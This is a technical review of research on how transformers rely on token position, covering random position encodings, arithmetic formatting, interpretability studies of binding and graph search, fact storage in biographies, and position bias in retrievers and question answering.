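If token positions are distinct whole numbers from 1 to L, an input can have at most L tokens. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) remove this limit in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* by drawing random fractions between 0 and 1, sorting them and multiplying them by 1,000. In one training step, five tokens might receive the positions 80, 350, 470, 620 and 910.

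At test, the position numbers are evenly spaced instead of random. If training used five-token inputs, a five-token test input gets 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900, while a ten-token input gets 50, 150 and so on up to 950. Longer inputs use smaller gaps to fit the same range, but shorter ones keep the spacing of the training length because wider gaps would have been rare in training.

Shimizu and colleagues combined the method with three encodings: the sinusoidal encoding, which adds a fixed pattern of waves to each token's vector; rotary encoding; and ALiBi, which lowers attention in proportion to distance. They trained 12-layer models on copying, reversing, sorting, arithmetic and turning commands into actions, then tested them on inputs up to about twice as long as those in training. With the sinusoidal encoding, copying was still about 80% accurate at twice the training length, while the accuracy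 of a model without position encoding had fallen to about 20% at one and a half times the training length. The method improved ALiBi's results on every task, but by less than it improved those of the other two encodings, and ALiBi still did worse than the model with no encoding on several tasks.

The results on ordinary language benchmarks are much weaker. The researchers trained models of about 100 million weights on web text and tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice or yes/no questions. For each set, they limited the training length to the median length of its questions. Average accuracy rose from 34.47% to 35.78% on the longer half of the questions and hardly changed on the shorter half (35.84% and 35.94%).

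Much of that gain comes from scores near chance. On WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy on longer items rose from 46.20% to 50.17%. On HellaSwag, where guessing would score 25%, both models scored about 35% on shorter items and 25% on longer ones, so random positions did not prevent the drop. These small models answer too few questions correctly to show much about length.

### The cost at trained lengths

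Ruoss and colleagues report that random positions had little effect on accuracy at trained lengths. Shimizu and colleagues found that the whole-number version often fell short even at those lengths and seemed to need more training. They trained for 40,000 steps, while Ruoss and colleagues trained for two million, which may explain the different results.

Randomising positions also lowered accuracy at trained lengths in a pretrained model. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine three facts scattered through a text of up to 8,000 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 95.1% accuracy at trained lengths and 63.0% at 128,000 tokens. Fine-tuning with random whole-number positions gave 82.9% and 72.8%. Some of the gain on long texts may come from YaRN, a method of rescaling rotary encodings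 for longer inputs, which only the model trained with random positions used at test.

Their own method uses YaRN throughout and gradually widens the range of random position numbers during training. It scored 91.4% at trained lengths and 83.9% at 128,000 tokens, compared with 90.5% and 67.2% for YaRN without random positions. In this version, random positions raised scores on long inputs without lowering them on short ones. On multiple-choice questions about real documents, the gain on longer inputs was only 1.5 points for this model and 4.4 for another, Olmo3-7B.

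### Random spaces and padding in arithmetic

Random spaces move the digits without changing the position encoding. Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to add numbers of two to ten digits by writing out each step, and inserted spaces at random places in the text. The table gives accuracy by number of digits. The last format in the table has no random spaces but at every step repeats the digits still to be added.

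| Format | 10 digits | 11 digits | 12 digits | 13 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random spaces | 100% | 99% | 9% | 0% |
| Remaining digits repeated | 100% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

With the ordinary format, GPT-2 left out digits and stopped after ten steps, whether it started from random weights or from pretraining on ordinary text. Pretraining covers positions up to 1,024, so untrained position vectors cannot explain the pretrained model's failure. It more likely learned a rule tied to particular places.

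The improvement from random spaces is harder to interpret. Spaces break the link between a digit and its position, but they also make the training examples longer, so spaced-out 10-digit sums may already have covered the positions that an 11-digit sum uses. Either effect could produce a gain of one digit.

Another experiment avoids this problem because the test numbers are no longer than those in training. Shen and colleagues trained models on plain sums of up to five digits and on dialogues in which a student asks a teacher for a sum. Few of the dialogues contained four- or five-digit sums. With ordinary spacing, the model solved 98% of plain five-digit sums but only 12% of those in dialogues. Adding random spaces to the plain sums raised accuracy in dialogues to 82%. Apparently, the model trained with ordinary spacing had learned to add only when the digits were in their usual positions.

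Deleting the position vectors also solved the dialogue problem (99%), but that model got only 1% of plain five-digit sums with ordinary spacing right. Removing a cue and randomising it have different effects, as with the deleted backgrounds in photographs.

For multiplication, the same researchers made positions more regular instead. They added leading zeros so that every factor had the same number of digits, for example writing 1001 as 01001. On products of two four-digit numbers, this raised accuracy from 8% to 73%, and also reversing the product's digits raised it to 100%. With both changes, a 12-layer model multiplied numbers of up to 12 digits almost perfectly. Padding strengthens the positional cue, which is the opposite of what a perturbation against shortcuts does. It makes the task easier up to the padded length but gives the model no practice with digits in other positions.

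### Same training loss, different results on longer sums

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) extended addition much further. They trained models on sums of up to 40 digits, and their best run solved over 98% of 100-digit sums. They wrote the numbers backwards, so each step needed only two digits and a carry. They also labelled every digit, so 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (before reversal). The model used random position numbers with FIRE, an encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance relative to the length of the input so far.

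The labels let a model match digits by content instead of counting places. Without them, every position encoding failed on longer sums. Each training example used consecutive labels starting at a random point in a set of 102, so the model saw all the labels needed for 100-digit sums while training on much shorter ones.

Zhou and colleagues then trained ten models that differed only in their initial random weights. All reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy at trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Changing the order of the training data also produced large differences, even when the initial weights were the same. Accuracy on long sums fluctuated during training too. A model with ten times as many weights was not noticeably more consistent.

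The measure of success exaggerates some of this variation because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If errors in different digits are independent, 99.98% accuracy per digit gives 98% accuracy on 100-digit sums, while 99% per digit gives only 37%. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Most runs may therefore have learned similar rules and applied them with different reliability.

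The effect of each perturbation depended on the model's position encoding. Random position numbers helped FIRE considerably but harmed KerpleLog, another relative encoding. Random spaces slightly helped KerpleLog and rotary encoding but harmed FIRE and models with no position encoding. Altabaa and colleagues likewise found that different tasks need different encodings for length generalisation.

### What success on longer inputs shows

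A model can do better on longer inputs because it has become familiar with the position values or because it has learned a structural solution. Accuracy alone cannot show which, but Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations in *Seeing to Generalize* by inserting noise tokens. This raised accuracy on longer inputs from 37.2% to 57.5%, but the model still relied partly on positional binding.

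Shimizu and colleagues drew training positions from a bell curve, which made numbers near the ends of the range rare. Accuracy on longer copying tasks was 0% when the test positions were evenly spaced and 81.9% when they followed the same bell curve. The training was the same in both cases, so a model can have a usable rule that fails completely on position values that were rare in training.

Failure on longer inputs is therefore ambiguous too. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the rotary model's attention peaked at the right distance at every length, but accuracy fell as its attention weight spread over more tokens.

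The task also determines what counts as a structural solution. Copying and reversing are defined by order, so a correct rule has to use position, and random position numbers only stop it from depending on particular values. In labelled addition, a model could match digits by their labels or by their places, and both methods give the right answer at any length if the digits stay in order. A cue-conflict test could keep the sums short and swap two labelled digits in one number, writing a4b2 + b9a3 instead of a4b2 + a3b9. A model that matches labels would still answer 81, while one that matches places would add 42 and 93.

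## What the insides of trained models show

Training on shuffled lists does not guarantee that a model will link items by content. Buzeta and colleagues trained a small transformer on shuffled lists of up to eight items. It answered questions about new lists of that size perfectly, but its activations showed that it linked the items by their positions.

### Colours, shapes and labels

In the task, a context lists coloured shapes, a second list gives each shape a label, and a question names a colour. Suppose the context is "red circle, green triangle, blue star" and the labels are triangle → b, star → c and circle → a. If the question is "red", the answer is a, because the red shape is the circle, whose label is a.

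The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer with rotary position encoding on contexts of two to eight pairs. They made the task harder in stages because a model that has to find the whole chain at once gets no credit for finding part of it. One stage shuffled the pairs and the list of labels to stop the model from memorising positions. The finished model averaged only 37.2% on contexts longer than eight pairs.

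They then trained the model further with noise tokens, pictures, or both. Noise tokens are placeholders masked from attention. Placing 100 of them between neighbouring pairs stretches an eight-pair context from 16 positions to more than 700. For the picture versions, a pretrained image encoder turned drawings of the coloured shapes into tokens that replaced the text context, but the labels and the question stayed as text. Training then returned to text, at first with one picture task for every four text tasks.

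The table gives average accuracy on longer text contexts, with standard errors where the paper reports them, and the kind of binding the researchers found.

| Training | Accuracy on longer contexts | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% (± 4.0) | Almost entirely positional |
| Text, then noise tokens | 57.5% (± 6.8) | Mostly positional |
| Pictures, then text | 69.5% (± 3.3) | Mostly symbolic |
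| Pictures, then text, then noise tokens | 83.6% | Mostly symbolic |

According to the paper's main text, no stage used more than eight objects. An appendix describes one text stage as supporting "up to 32 items", which presumably refers to the number of different labels.

### The interchange test

To identify the binding, the researchers used an interchange test devised by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), a form of activation patching in which each kind of binding would lead to a different answer.

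For example, the question about red above can be paired with a second input whose context is "blue star, red circle, green triangle". The second input has the labels star → d, circle → e and triangle → f, and its question is "green", so the right answer is f. The researcher stores the activation at the position where the model gives this answer and inserts it into the run on the first input. If the activation represents a place (the third), the model now answers c, the label of the blue star, which is third in the first context. If it represents green or the triangle, the model answers b. If it already contains the answer, the model answers f. If the model still answers a, the activation had no effect.

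All four text-only runs bound by position, though at different layers (layer 5 in one run and layer 11 in another, for example). Noise tokens made binding only slightly more symbolic. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that the noise made it harder to count places, but they describe inserting exactly 100 tokens each time, so every pair would still have a fixed place. Random position numbers widen the range of positions and make position less informative, while such noise only widens the range.

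The picture-trained models bound by content with all three image encoders the researchers tried.

### Three circuits

The researchers then worked out how each model did its binding. They blocked attention between chosen tokens to see which connections the answer depended on, and trained probes to read colours, shapes and positions from the activations. They found three circuits, meaning sets of connections that together do the task. For the question about red, the circuits work as follows.

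- **Positional.** The question token finds "red" in the context and copies its place, the first, which the answer token then picks up. Separately, "circle" in the list of labels finds "circle" in the context, copies its place and passes it to the label a. The answer token chooses the label with the same place as its own.
- **Symbolic, with colour as the key.** In the context, "circle" picks up "red" from the token beside it. In the list of labels, "circle" copies "red" from there and passes it to a. The answer token takes "red" from the question and chooses the label that carries "red".
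- **Symbolic, with shape as the key.** "Circle" again picks up "red" in the context. The question token then looks for a shape marked red, finds the circle and passes "circle" to the answer token. The label a has taken "circle" from the token beside it, so the two match.

Probes could read the colour from the shape's token in the picture-trained models but not in the text-only models, so the text-only models never represented "red circle" as a unit. Every picture-trained run used a symbolic circuit, but whether the key was colour or shape depended on the random seed and the image encoder.

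Shuffling did not prevent positional binding because the positional circuit finds "red" by matching content, wherever it appears, and only then passes on its place instead of a colour. Reordering the context changes the place found for the question and the place found for the label in the same way, so they still match. Unlike copying a path from an ordered list, this circuit does not rely on an item's place to reveal its role. It still needs familiar places, so it works badly on longer contexts.

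### Pictures as the cause

Buzeta and colleagues attribute the change to the arbitrary positions of shapes in a picture. If a red circle can appear anywhere, its position does not help the model link it to a label, so the model has to use content. This is plausible, but their four models do not isolate the cause.

Picture training required noise training first, so even the model in the third row of the table had already trained with noise tokens. It had also trained on an extra text task, naming the shape that went with a colour or the colour that went with a shape. Naming the shape is the first half of the retrieval task, and training on it separately could encourage a model to link colour and shape. None of the four models trained on this extra task without also training on pictures.

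Pictures also differ from text in that a small patch can show both a colour and part of an outline, so the encoder may supply colour and shape already joined.

The accuracy figures are uncertain too. The 12-point gap between noise alone and pictures is about 1.6 times its standard error, if the runs are treated as independent. The evidence for a change of mechanism is stronger, because all the text-only runs used a positional mechanism and all the picture-trained runs used a symbolic one.

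The researchers also compared released Qwen language models with the versions that accept images, which relied more on content in each of three generations. At the layer where patching had the largest effect, the ratio of symbolic to positional signals rose from 1.38 to 1.50 in Qwen 2, from 1.22 to 1.28 in Qwen 2.5 and from 1.82 to 2.46 in Qwen 3. On a text-only retrieval task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0% and Qwen3-8B 62.6%.

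This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of pictures, because the models may differ in other ways, such as how much additional text they trained on. Both models in each pair are "Instruct" versions in the first two generations, but only the image model is in Qwen 3, which shows by far the largest difference. The text-only models also had ratios above 1, so by this measure they already relied more on content than on position.

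### Three models that search graphs

For graph problems, researchers can specify what each step of a search should compute and then look for that computation in the network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) did this for paths in trees. Two other studies examined different kinds of graph, and all three used shuffled edges.

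| | Brinkmann and colleagues | *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Path from the root of a tree to a leaf | Next node towards a goal in a directed graph without cycles | Shortest path in an undirected graph |
| Largest graph | 16 nodes | 41 nodes | 10 nodes |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Randomised | Edge order | Edge order and node names, with control over the shapes of graphs | Edge order, order of nodes within an edge, node list and node names |
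| Algorithm | Backward search, one level per layer | Merging sets of reachable nodes | Comparing distances between edges |
| Main evidence | Swapping activations between trees | Altering attention weights and inputs | Correlations and a handwritten version |

### Climbing a tree

Brinkmann and colleagues' model produced the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. Its first layer copies the source of each edge onto the token for the edge's end. A probe at that token identified the edge with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The model also copies the goal to the last position in the input. Each later layer carries out one step of the backward search, climbing one level of the tree, so the model can climb at most five levels.

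To verify this, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a more demanding form of activation patching. If layer 3 only supplies the node two levels above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They swapped outputs on this basis and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

Here L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, L_model is the loss of the intact model and L_random is the loss from guessing. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges.

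For longer paths, the model also starts searches from other nodes. It stores these partial paths at positions whose own content it does not need, such as commas, and joins them at the end. Replacing the activations at these positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones.

The model still ties some positions to particular node names. For example, one of the positions that store partial paths usually holds a path starting from node 6. The path starts from another node only if 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared in the list. This arbitrary pairing does no harm, because the model can use partial paths from many different nodes.

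The last two layers also help the model avoid dead ends. For each edge, they raise the score of the node it starts from and lower the score of the node it leads to, but they ignore edges that start at the current node. A node in the middle of the tree therefore gains about as much as it loses, and a leaf elsewhere in the tree only loses. A child of the current node that has children of its own only gains, so its score rises relative to the others. Causal scrubbing of these two layers made the model confidently wrong on long paths, so backward search alone does not describe what they do.

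The restriction to lists that run from the leaves to the root matters most for the searches that produce the partial paths, because the order determines which edges come early enough for each search to use. The main search takes place after the whole list, so it should depend less on the order. The researchers' preliminary observations suggest that the mechanisms are similar for other orders, with some changes in which positions store the partial paths.

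### How the training graphs determined whether search emerged

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* compares models trained on different kinds of graphs. For the "naïve" set, the researchers joined nodes at random. Most of these problems require looking only one or two steps ahead, and the model trained on them did badly on problems requiring five steps, even though its training data included some. The "star" set consisted of chains leading out from the start node. A model trained on it did reasonably well on the researchers' most varied graphs, but less well on the naïve ones.

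For that varied set, called "balanced", the researchers made every search length equally common and removed clues from the shape of the graph. In a simple version, the start would always be the only node with no incoming edge, so they often added a chain leading into it. They also added extra nodes, some with many edges. The model trained on this set was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. The edges were in random order throughout, so the difference came from the graphs, not the shuffling.

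In the successful models, each node's token collects the set of nodes reachable from that node. In the path 4, 9, 2, 7, node 4 first records 9, 9 records 2, and 2 records 7. In the next layer, 4 adds the set stored at 9, which contains 2, and 9 adds the set stored at 2, which contains 7. One more merge adds 7 to the set stored at 4. The distance covered can double with every layer, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' main search advances one level per layer. The same process can run backward, storing the nodes from which each node is reachable.

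To find this algorithm, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time and noted which ones affected the answer. They then changed node names and removed position signals to find out what each important weight depended on. They counted an answer as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every node on the path to the last token. The method explained almost all answers from the trained models but did not find the algorithm in an untrained network, so it does not detect merging everywhere. However, the criterion includes merges based on position as well as on matching names, so the method identifies the search without showing that all the binding is symbolic.

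A model that learned the algorithm from searches of up to 12 steps could also handle searches of 13 and 14 steps, but no longer ones. Its layers often merged smaller sets than they could have, and these smaller sets had been enough for the training problems. As graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did not help.

### Distances between edges

Cohen and colleagues randomised more than the other two studies and found a less familiar algorithm. Their best model reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs, and they found no sign of standard shortest-path methods.

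Their explanation uses the line graph, in which each edge of the original graph becomes a node, and two nodes are neighbours if the original edges share an end. The line graph's normalised Laplacian is a matrix with 1 on its diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) for neighbours i and j with dᵢ and dⱼ connections, and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually from neighbour to neighbour, so they can serve as coordinates that place nearby edges close together.

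After the first layer, distances between the model's representations of edges correlated closely with distances in these coordinates (0.92 in the four-head model). In the second layer, one kind of attention head attends to edges at the current node and another to edges at the target. Cohen and colleagues propose that the model compares these two groups and follows the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target.

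The researchers wrote a program that does this, and it scored 99.32%. The similar accuracy is not strong evidence that the model works the same way, because a standard shortest-path program would score 100% using a different method. The researchers' program also used more coordinates for some graphs than for others, and they seem to have increased the number until it found the right path.

A prediction about model size gives better support. Graphs with ten nodes have up to 45 edges, so the full set of coordinates should need vectors with at least 45 numbers. Models with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, while one with 32 did not. The smaller model learned the task when graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. Too little capacity could limit other algorithms in a similar way, though, and the researchers did not alter the edge representations to see whether the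 path changed.

The correlation is also an average over 100 reorderings and renamings of each graph. In any one list, the model processes the token for an early edge without information about later edges, so its distances may be less accurate there.

In these studies, models trained on shuffled edges learned three different algorithms. The tasks and the number of layers also differed, so the studies do not show how much the choice of perturbation mattered.

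### Where a model stores a fact

For biographies, the equivalent of binding is the link between a person's name and the facts about them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, answered 9.7% of questions correctly on average. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the average was 96.6%.

When completing a biography, the models trained on one biography per person predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But increasing the model size or training for 1,350 passes through the data did not enable them to answer questions about those facts.

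To find out where the facts were stored, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes at six points in a biography, each just before one of the six facts. Each probe had to predict the first token of a later fact. At the earliest point, the model has processed the person's name and the opening words of a sentence, but none of the facts. If a probe can predict the employer there, the model has linked the employer to the name. The table gives probe accuracy at that point and accuracy on questions.

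| Biographies of each person | Birth date | Birth city | Employer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the usual order | 100% | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 26.1% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five orders | 96.1% | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, in the usual order | 100% | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five wordings, in random orders | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

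In the first row, the employer became predictable only at the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date, the university and the subject of study. A question contains only the name, so it lacks the text the model needs to recall the fact. The birth date is an exception because it always came straight after the name. Accuracy on questions about birth dates was 33%, which accounts for more than half of the 9.7% average.

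### Why one reordered biography made things worse

The probe results for birth city and employer are higher in the second row than in the first, mostly because of how the test works rather than because a random order links more facts to the name. In a random order, the birth city is the first fact for one person in six. For those people, the earliest probe sits immediately before the city, where prediction is easy. If the probe were always right for them and guessed for everyone else with 2.5% accuracy, it would be right 18.8% of the time overall, close to the measured 19.2%.

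The later points also fit this explanation. Among people whose birth city has not yet appeared, the city comes next for one in five at the second point and one in two at the fifth. A probe that was right whenever the city came next and guessed for the rest would score 22.0% and 51.3%, and the actual scores were 22.9% and 53.3%. The model had therefore linked the birth city to the name for hardly anyone, except perhaps those whose biography began with it.

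A single random order also removes the advantage that birth dates had. Each person still has only one fixed text, so the model can still memorise every fact as a continuation of the sentences before it. But only a sixth of people have their birth date next to their name. The rest have another fact there, so the model has to learn from a mixture of arrangements. Allen-Zhu and Li say only that this makes the facts harder to extract, so the details of this explanation are an inference from their probe results.

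When each person's sentences appear in several orders, the sentences before a fact vary but the name always comes first, so the name becomes the most reliable cue. This is why repeating the same six sentences in five orders raised accuracy to 70%. Varying the wording but keeping the order fixed helped less, because the same facts still always came before the employer.

Another experiment tested this by keeping some facts together. The wording and overall order varied, but the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the subject, and the employer before the place of work. Probes predicted the second fact in each pair much better once the first had appeared, because the model had partly linked the second fact to the first instead of to the name.

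A model can also learn to answer questions about a person without seeing varied biographies of that person. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Giving only some people varied biographies also improved answers about the others.

### Linking the mechanism to the perturbation

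Some rules give the same answers on every ordinary test within the trained range. In the colour task, positional and symbolic binding both give the right answer for any context of up to eight pairs, in any order, so no question about such a context can distinguish them. The interchange test can distinguish them because it combines activations from two inputs inside the network, which makes the two rules give different answers.

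We cannot predict how reliable a mechanism will be on new inputs just by identifying it. The models trained on pictures already bound by content, but further training with noise made them considerably more accurate on longer contexts without changing the main type of binding. Even a symbolic circuit makes some use of position, because it has to match each shape to the colour beside it.

Researchers can tell whether a perturbation caused a mechanism only by comparing models that differ in nothing else. Allen-Zhu and Li made this comparison by using the same model and training settings for each collection of biographies. As the order and wording of the biographies became more varied, facts became predictable from the name and accuracy on questions rose. The variety clearly caused the improvement, but the probes do not prove that the model uses the information at the name.

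The graph studies show that transformers can learn to search when edge order is random, but not that random order made them do so. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* varies the graphs but always uses random edge order. Neither Brinkmann and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues report models trained on unshuffled lists. Lin and colleagues did compare ordered and shuffled equations, and found that shuffling removed the dependence on order but led to number chaining.

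It is unclear what a model would learn from Brinkmann and colleagues' trees if the edge lists were not shuffled. If the edges were listed level by level, edges from other branches would lie between those on the path, so copying the list in order would not give the path. The model might have had to learn to search anyway. Their model trained in less than 24 hours on one graphics card, so training another on ordered lists and repeating the causal scrubbing would take little compute. If the second model also climbed the tree from the goal, shuffling would not be the reason the model learned that algorithm, though it might still be the reason the algorithm works on lists in any order.

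## Fine-tuning experiments on pretrained language models and retrievers

A pretrained model has learned from a large collection of text, and fine-tuning adapts it to a particular task with a smaller set of examples. Pretraining can leave the model with tendencies that a perturbation has to overcome, but it can also supply features that the structural solution needs.

### Where the answer stands in a document

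Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, ran a controlled comparison of a kind the graph studies lack. A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and documents into vectors and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. These models tend to miss documents whose relevant passage comes late. Earlier research looked mainly for causes in the architecture, but common training sets also place most relevant passages near the start.

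The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write queries that only one part could answer. Three ranking models then scored each part against the query. The researchers kept a query only if all three models scored the intended part highest by a clear margin, and about 16% of the 2.9 million candidates passed. Queries about beginnings passed five times as often as queries about middles, so training on the whole pool would have reintroduced the skew toward beginnings. To avoid this, the researchers drew four training sets of about 40,940 examples each, matched for document length. The answer was always in the beginning in one set, the middle in another and the end in a third, while the fourth set mixed the three positions equally.

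Eight base models were fine-tuned on each set, for a total of 32 runs. Half of the models let every token attend to every other, and half let tokens attend only to earlier ones. The models also differed in their position encodings, and one had none.

To measure the bias, the researchers grouped test questions by where the answer stood and computed a ranking score for each group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right document is nearer the top of the first ten results. The position sensitivity index compares the worst group with the best:

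PSI = 1 − (lowest group score)/(highest group score).

For example, the Qwen3-0.6B model trained on beginnings scored 0.672 when the answer started in the first 100 characters and 0.407 when it started after the 500th, which gives a PSI of about 0.39. The table shows the mean score and the PSI for four of the eight models on SQuAD-PosQ, a set of short passages.

| Base model | Beginning only | Middle only | End only | Balanced |
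|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.438 / 0.281 | 0.432 / 0.371 | 0.408 / 0.533 | 0.487 / 0.136 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.490 / 0.348 | 0.564 / 0.166 | 0.499 / 0.335 | 0.557 / 0.082 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0.231 / 0.592 | 0.287 / 0.233 | 0.244 / 0.431 | 0.283 / 0.080 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.546 / 0.395 | 0.626 / 0.283 | 0.556 / 0.409 | 0.655 / 0.068 |

All eight models ranked documents best when the answer was near the position their training data had favoured. Balanced training gave the lowest PSI in every case. Yu and colleagues report a reduction of 56–87% across three benchmarks, measured against each model's worst skewed run. Measured against each model's least sensitive skewed run, the reduction is 23–76%.

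Balanced training did not always give the best mean score. On SQuAD-PosQ, middle-only training beat it by 0.004 to 0.007 for three models, including two in the table, probably because a retriever that favours the middle of a short passage is never very far from the answer. On longer web documents, balanced training beat every skewed set by at least 0.026.

### What the retrievers learned

The beginning of an article often defines its subject, so a model trained on beginnings might learn to prefer definitions rather than early positions. To separate these effects, the researchers moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document. This changed the average score by up to 0.377 for ModernBERT-base trained on beginnings, but by at most 0.007 after balanced training. Position therefore explained most of the preference, though content still had some influence in the Qwen3 model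 trained on beginnings.

The bias also depends on position information. When the researchers set BERT's position vectors to zero and kept them at zero during training, its preference for the beginning or the end almost disappeared, while its ranking scores stayed at 0.39–0.47. The model without a position encoding still became biased, presumably because its tokens can attend only to earlier ones, which gives it indirect information about order.

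Training on beginnings seems to teach the model which part of a document its vector should describe. Removing the first third of a document changed the Qwen3 model's vector by 0.014 before fine-tuning and by 0.257 after training on beginnings, with no query involved. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that position becomes a shortcut because it helps separate right documents from wrong ones, but every document has a beginning, so position alone cannot identify the document that answers a query. Ignoring everything after the beginning is still a shortcut, since it fails when the answer is elsewhere.

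Some earlier tendencies survived fine-tuning. In another test, the researchers moved the relevant passage through ten places in a document and measured how similar the document's vector was to the query's. GPT-2-medium gave the highest similarity when the passage came last, even after training on data where it came at the beginning or middle. BERT, when trained on data where the passage came at the end, gave the highest similarity at the sixth place rather than the ninth or tenth. Both models' rankings still followed their training data, so vector similarity does not always predict which documents a model will rank highest.

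Standard benchmarks can hide the problem. On three widely used test sets, the models trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced models averaged 0.345. In two of the three, the relevant passage usually comes early, which favors models that use the shortcut. Its position varies more in the third, where the balanced models scored higher (0.393 against 0.351). As in the two-feature example, removing a cue lowers accuracy when the test data share the training data's bias.

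The bias also affects systems that rely on the retriever. The researchers gave a fixed language model the top-ranked document and asked it to answer the question. The PSI of its answers fell from 0.448 with the worst of the skewed retrievers to 0.104 with the balanced one. All of these results come from synthetic queries and a simple training recipe, and the researchers have not tested the remedy in a production search system.

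### Answers confined to the first sentence

Yu and colleagues could balance their data because they generated it themselves. If an existing dataset is skewed, the only option left may be to change its texts.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, compared several such changes. Their models answer a question by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They took SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and kept only the 28,263 training examples whose answer was in the first sentence. They fine-tuned BERT on these and tested it on ordinary questions. The table gives F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

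| Training data or method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the same size | 85.06 |
| Answers only in the first sentence | 37.48 |
| The same, with sentences shuffled | 81.90 |
| The same, with each passage cut to its first sentence | 81.18 |
| The same, with random position numbers | 50.49 |
| The same, with a loss that corrects for position | 81.64 |

Without any change, BERT scored 85.81 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.12 on the rest. It could answer questions, but it had learned to look for the answer in the first sentence.

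Random position numbers helped far less than shuffling. How much a perturbation randomises a cue can matter as much as which cue it targets, and here the randomisation was weak. Ko and colleagues drew 384 numbers from a range of only 512, so the 30th token gets a number near 40, usually between about 36 and 44. Early tokens therefore still have low numbers, and the cue remains informative. Ruoss and colleagues later used a similar method for longer inputs, but they spread at most 40 training tokens over a range of 2,048.

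The corrected loss leaves the texts unchanged. During training, it adds a score for being in the first sentence to the model's own scores, so the model gains little from learning what position already predicts. The researchers remove the added score at test time. They prefer this method to shuffling because shuffled sentences no longer form a coherent text, and a model trained on them cannot learn to combine information across sentences. Shuffling worked on SQuAD partly because a single sentence is enough to answer most of its questions. The researchers also warn that shuffling whole sentences preserves finer cues, such as an answer's place within its sentence.

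### Replacing names with shuffled markers

A model can also answer a question from general knowledge without reading the passage. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (*Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, 2015) addressed this problem before pretrained language models were common. They turned summaries of news articles into questions by deleting one name or other entity, which the model had to recover from the article. A model trained on many *Daily Mail* articles could predict that X is "cancer" in "Could Saccharin help beat X?" from the question alone.

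The researchers therefore replaced every entity with a marker such as "ent212", using the same marker wherever an article or its question referred to that entity. They reassigned the markers at random each time they loaded an example. A network could not learn facts about "ent212", because the marker stood for a different entity the next time.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that, with the entities renamed, a model could answer only by using the article, so accuracy would measure reading comprehension. The first claim is reasonable, but a model can use an article without understanding it. One of their baselines compared the words of the question with the words around each candidate and chose the closest match. It got 50.9% of the CNN questions right, and the best neural network got 63.8%. Choosing the most frequent entity that the question didn't mention gave 39.3%. Renaming stops a model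 from using knowledge about particular names, but the model can still use word matching and frequency.

The researchers also did not report how the same networks performed with the original names, so their results cannot show how much the renaming affected performance. According to *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016), later research by Chen, Bolton and Manning found the renaming less effective than expected.

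When replacing names with markers improves accuracy, the reason may not be that it blocks a shortcut. *Question Answering from Unstructured Text by Retrieval and Comprehension* (2017) reports gains from the replacement but points out that most names appear only a few times, so a network barely trains their vectors. The markers recur in many articles, so their vectors get much more training. Both explanations predict higher accuracy, but testing only on common names would help distinguish them, because those names have well-trained vectors.

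### Swapping subject and object

Shuffling and renaming preserve the answer. Another approach changes the answer but keeps the cue fixed, so the model has to rely on other changes in the input.

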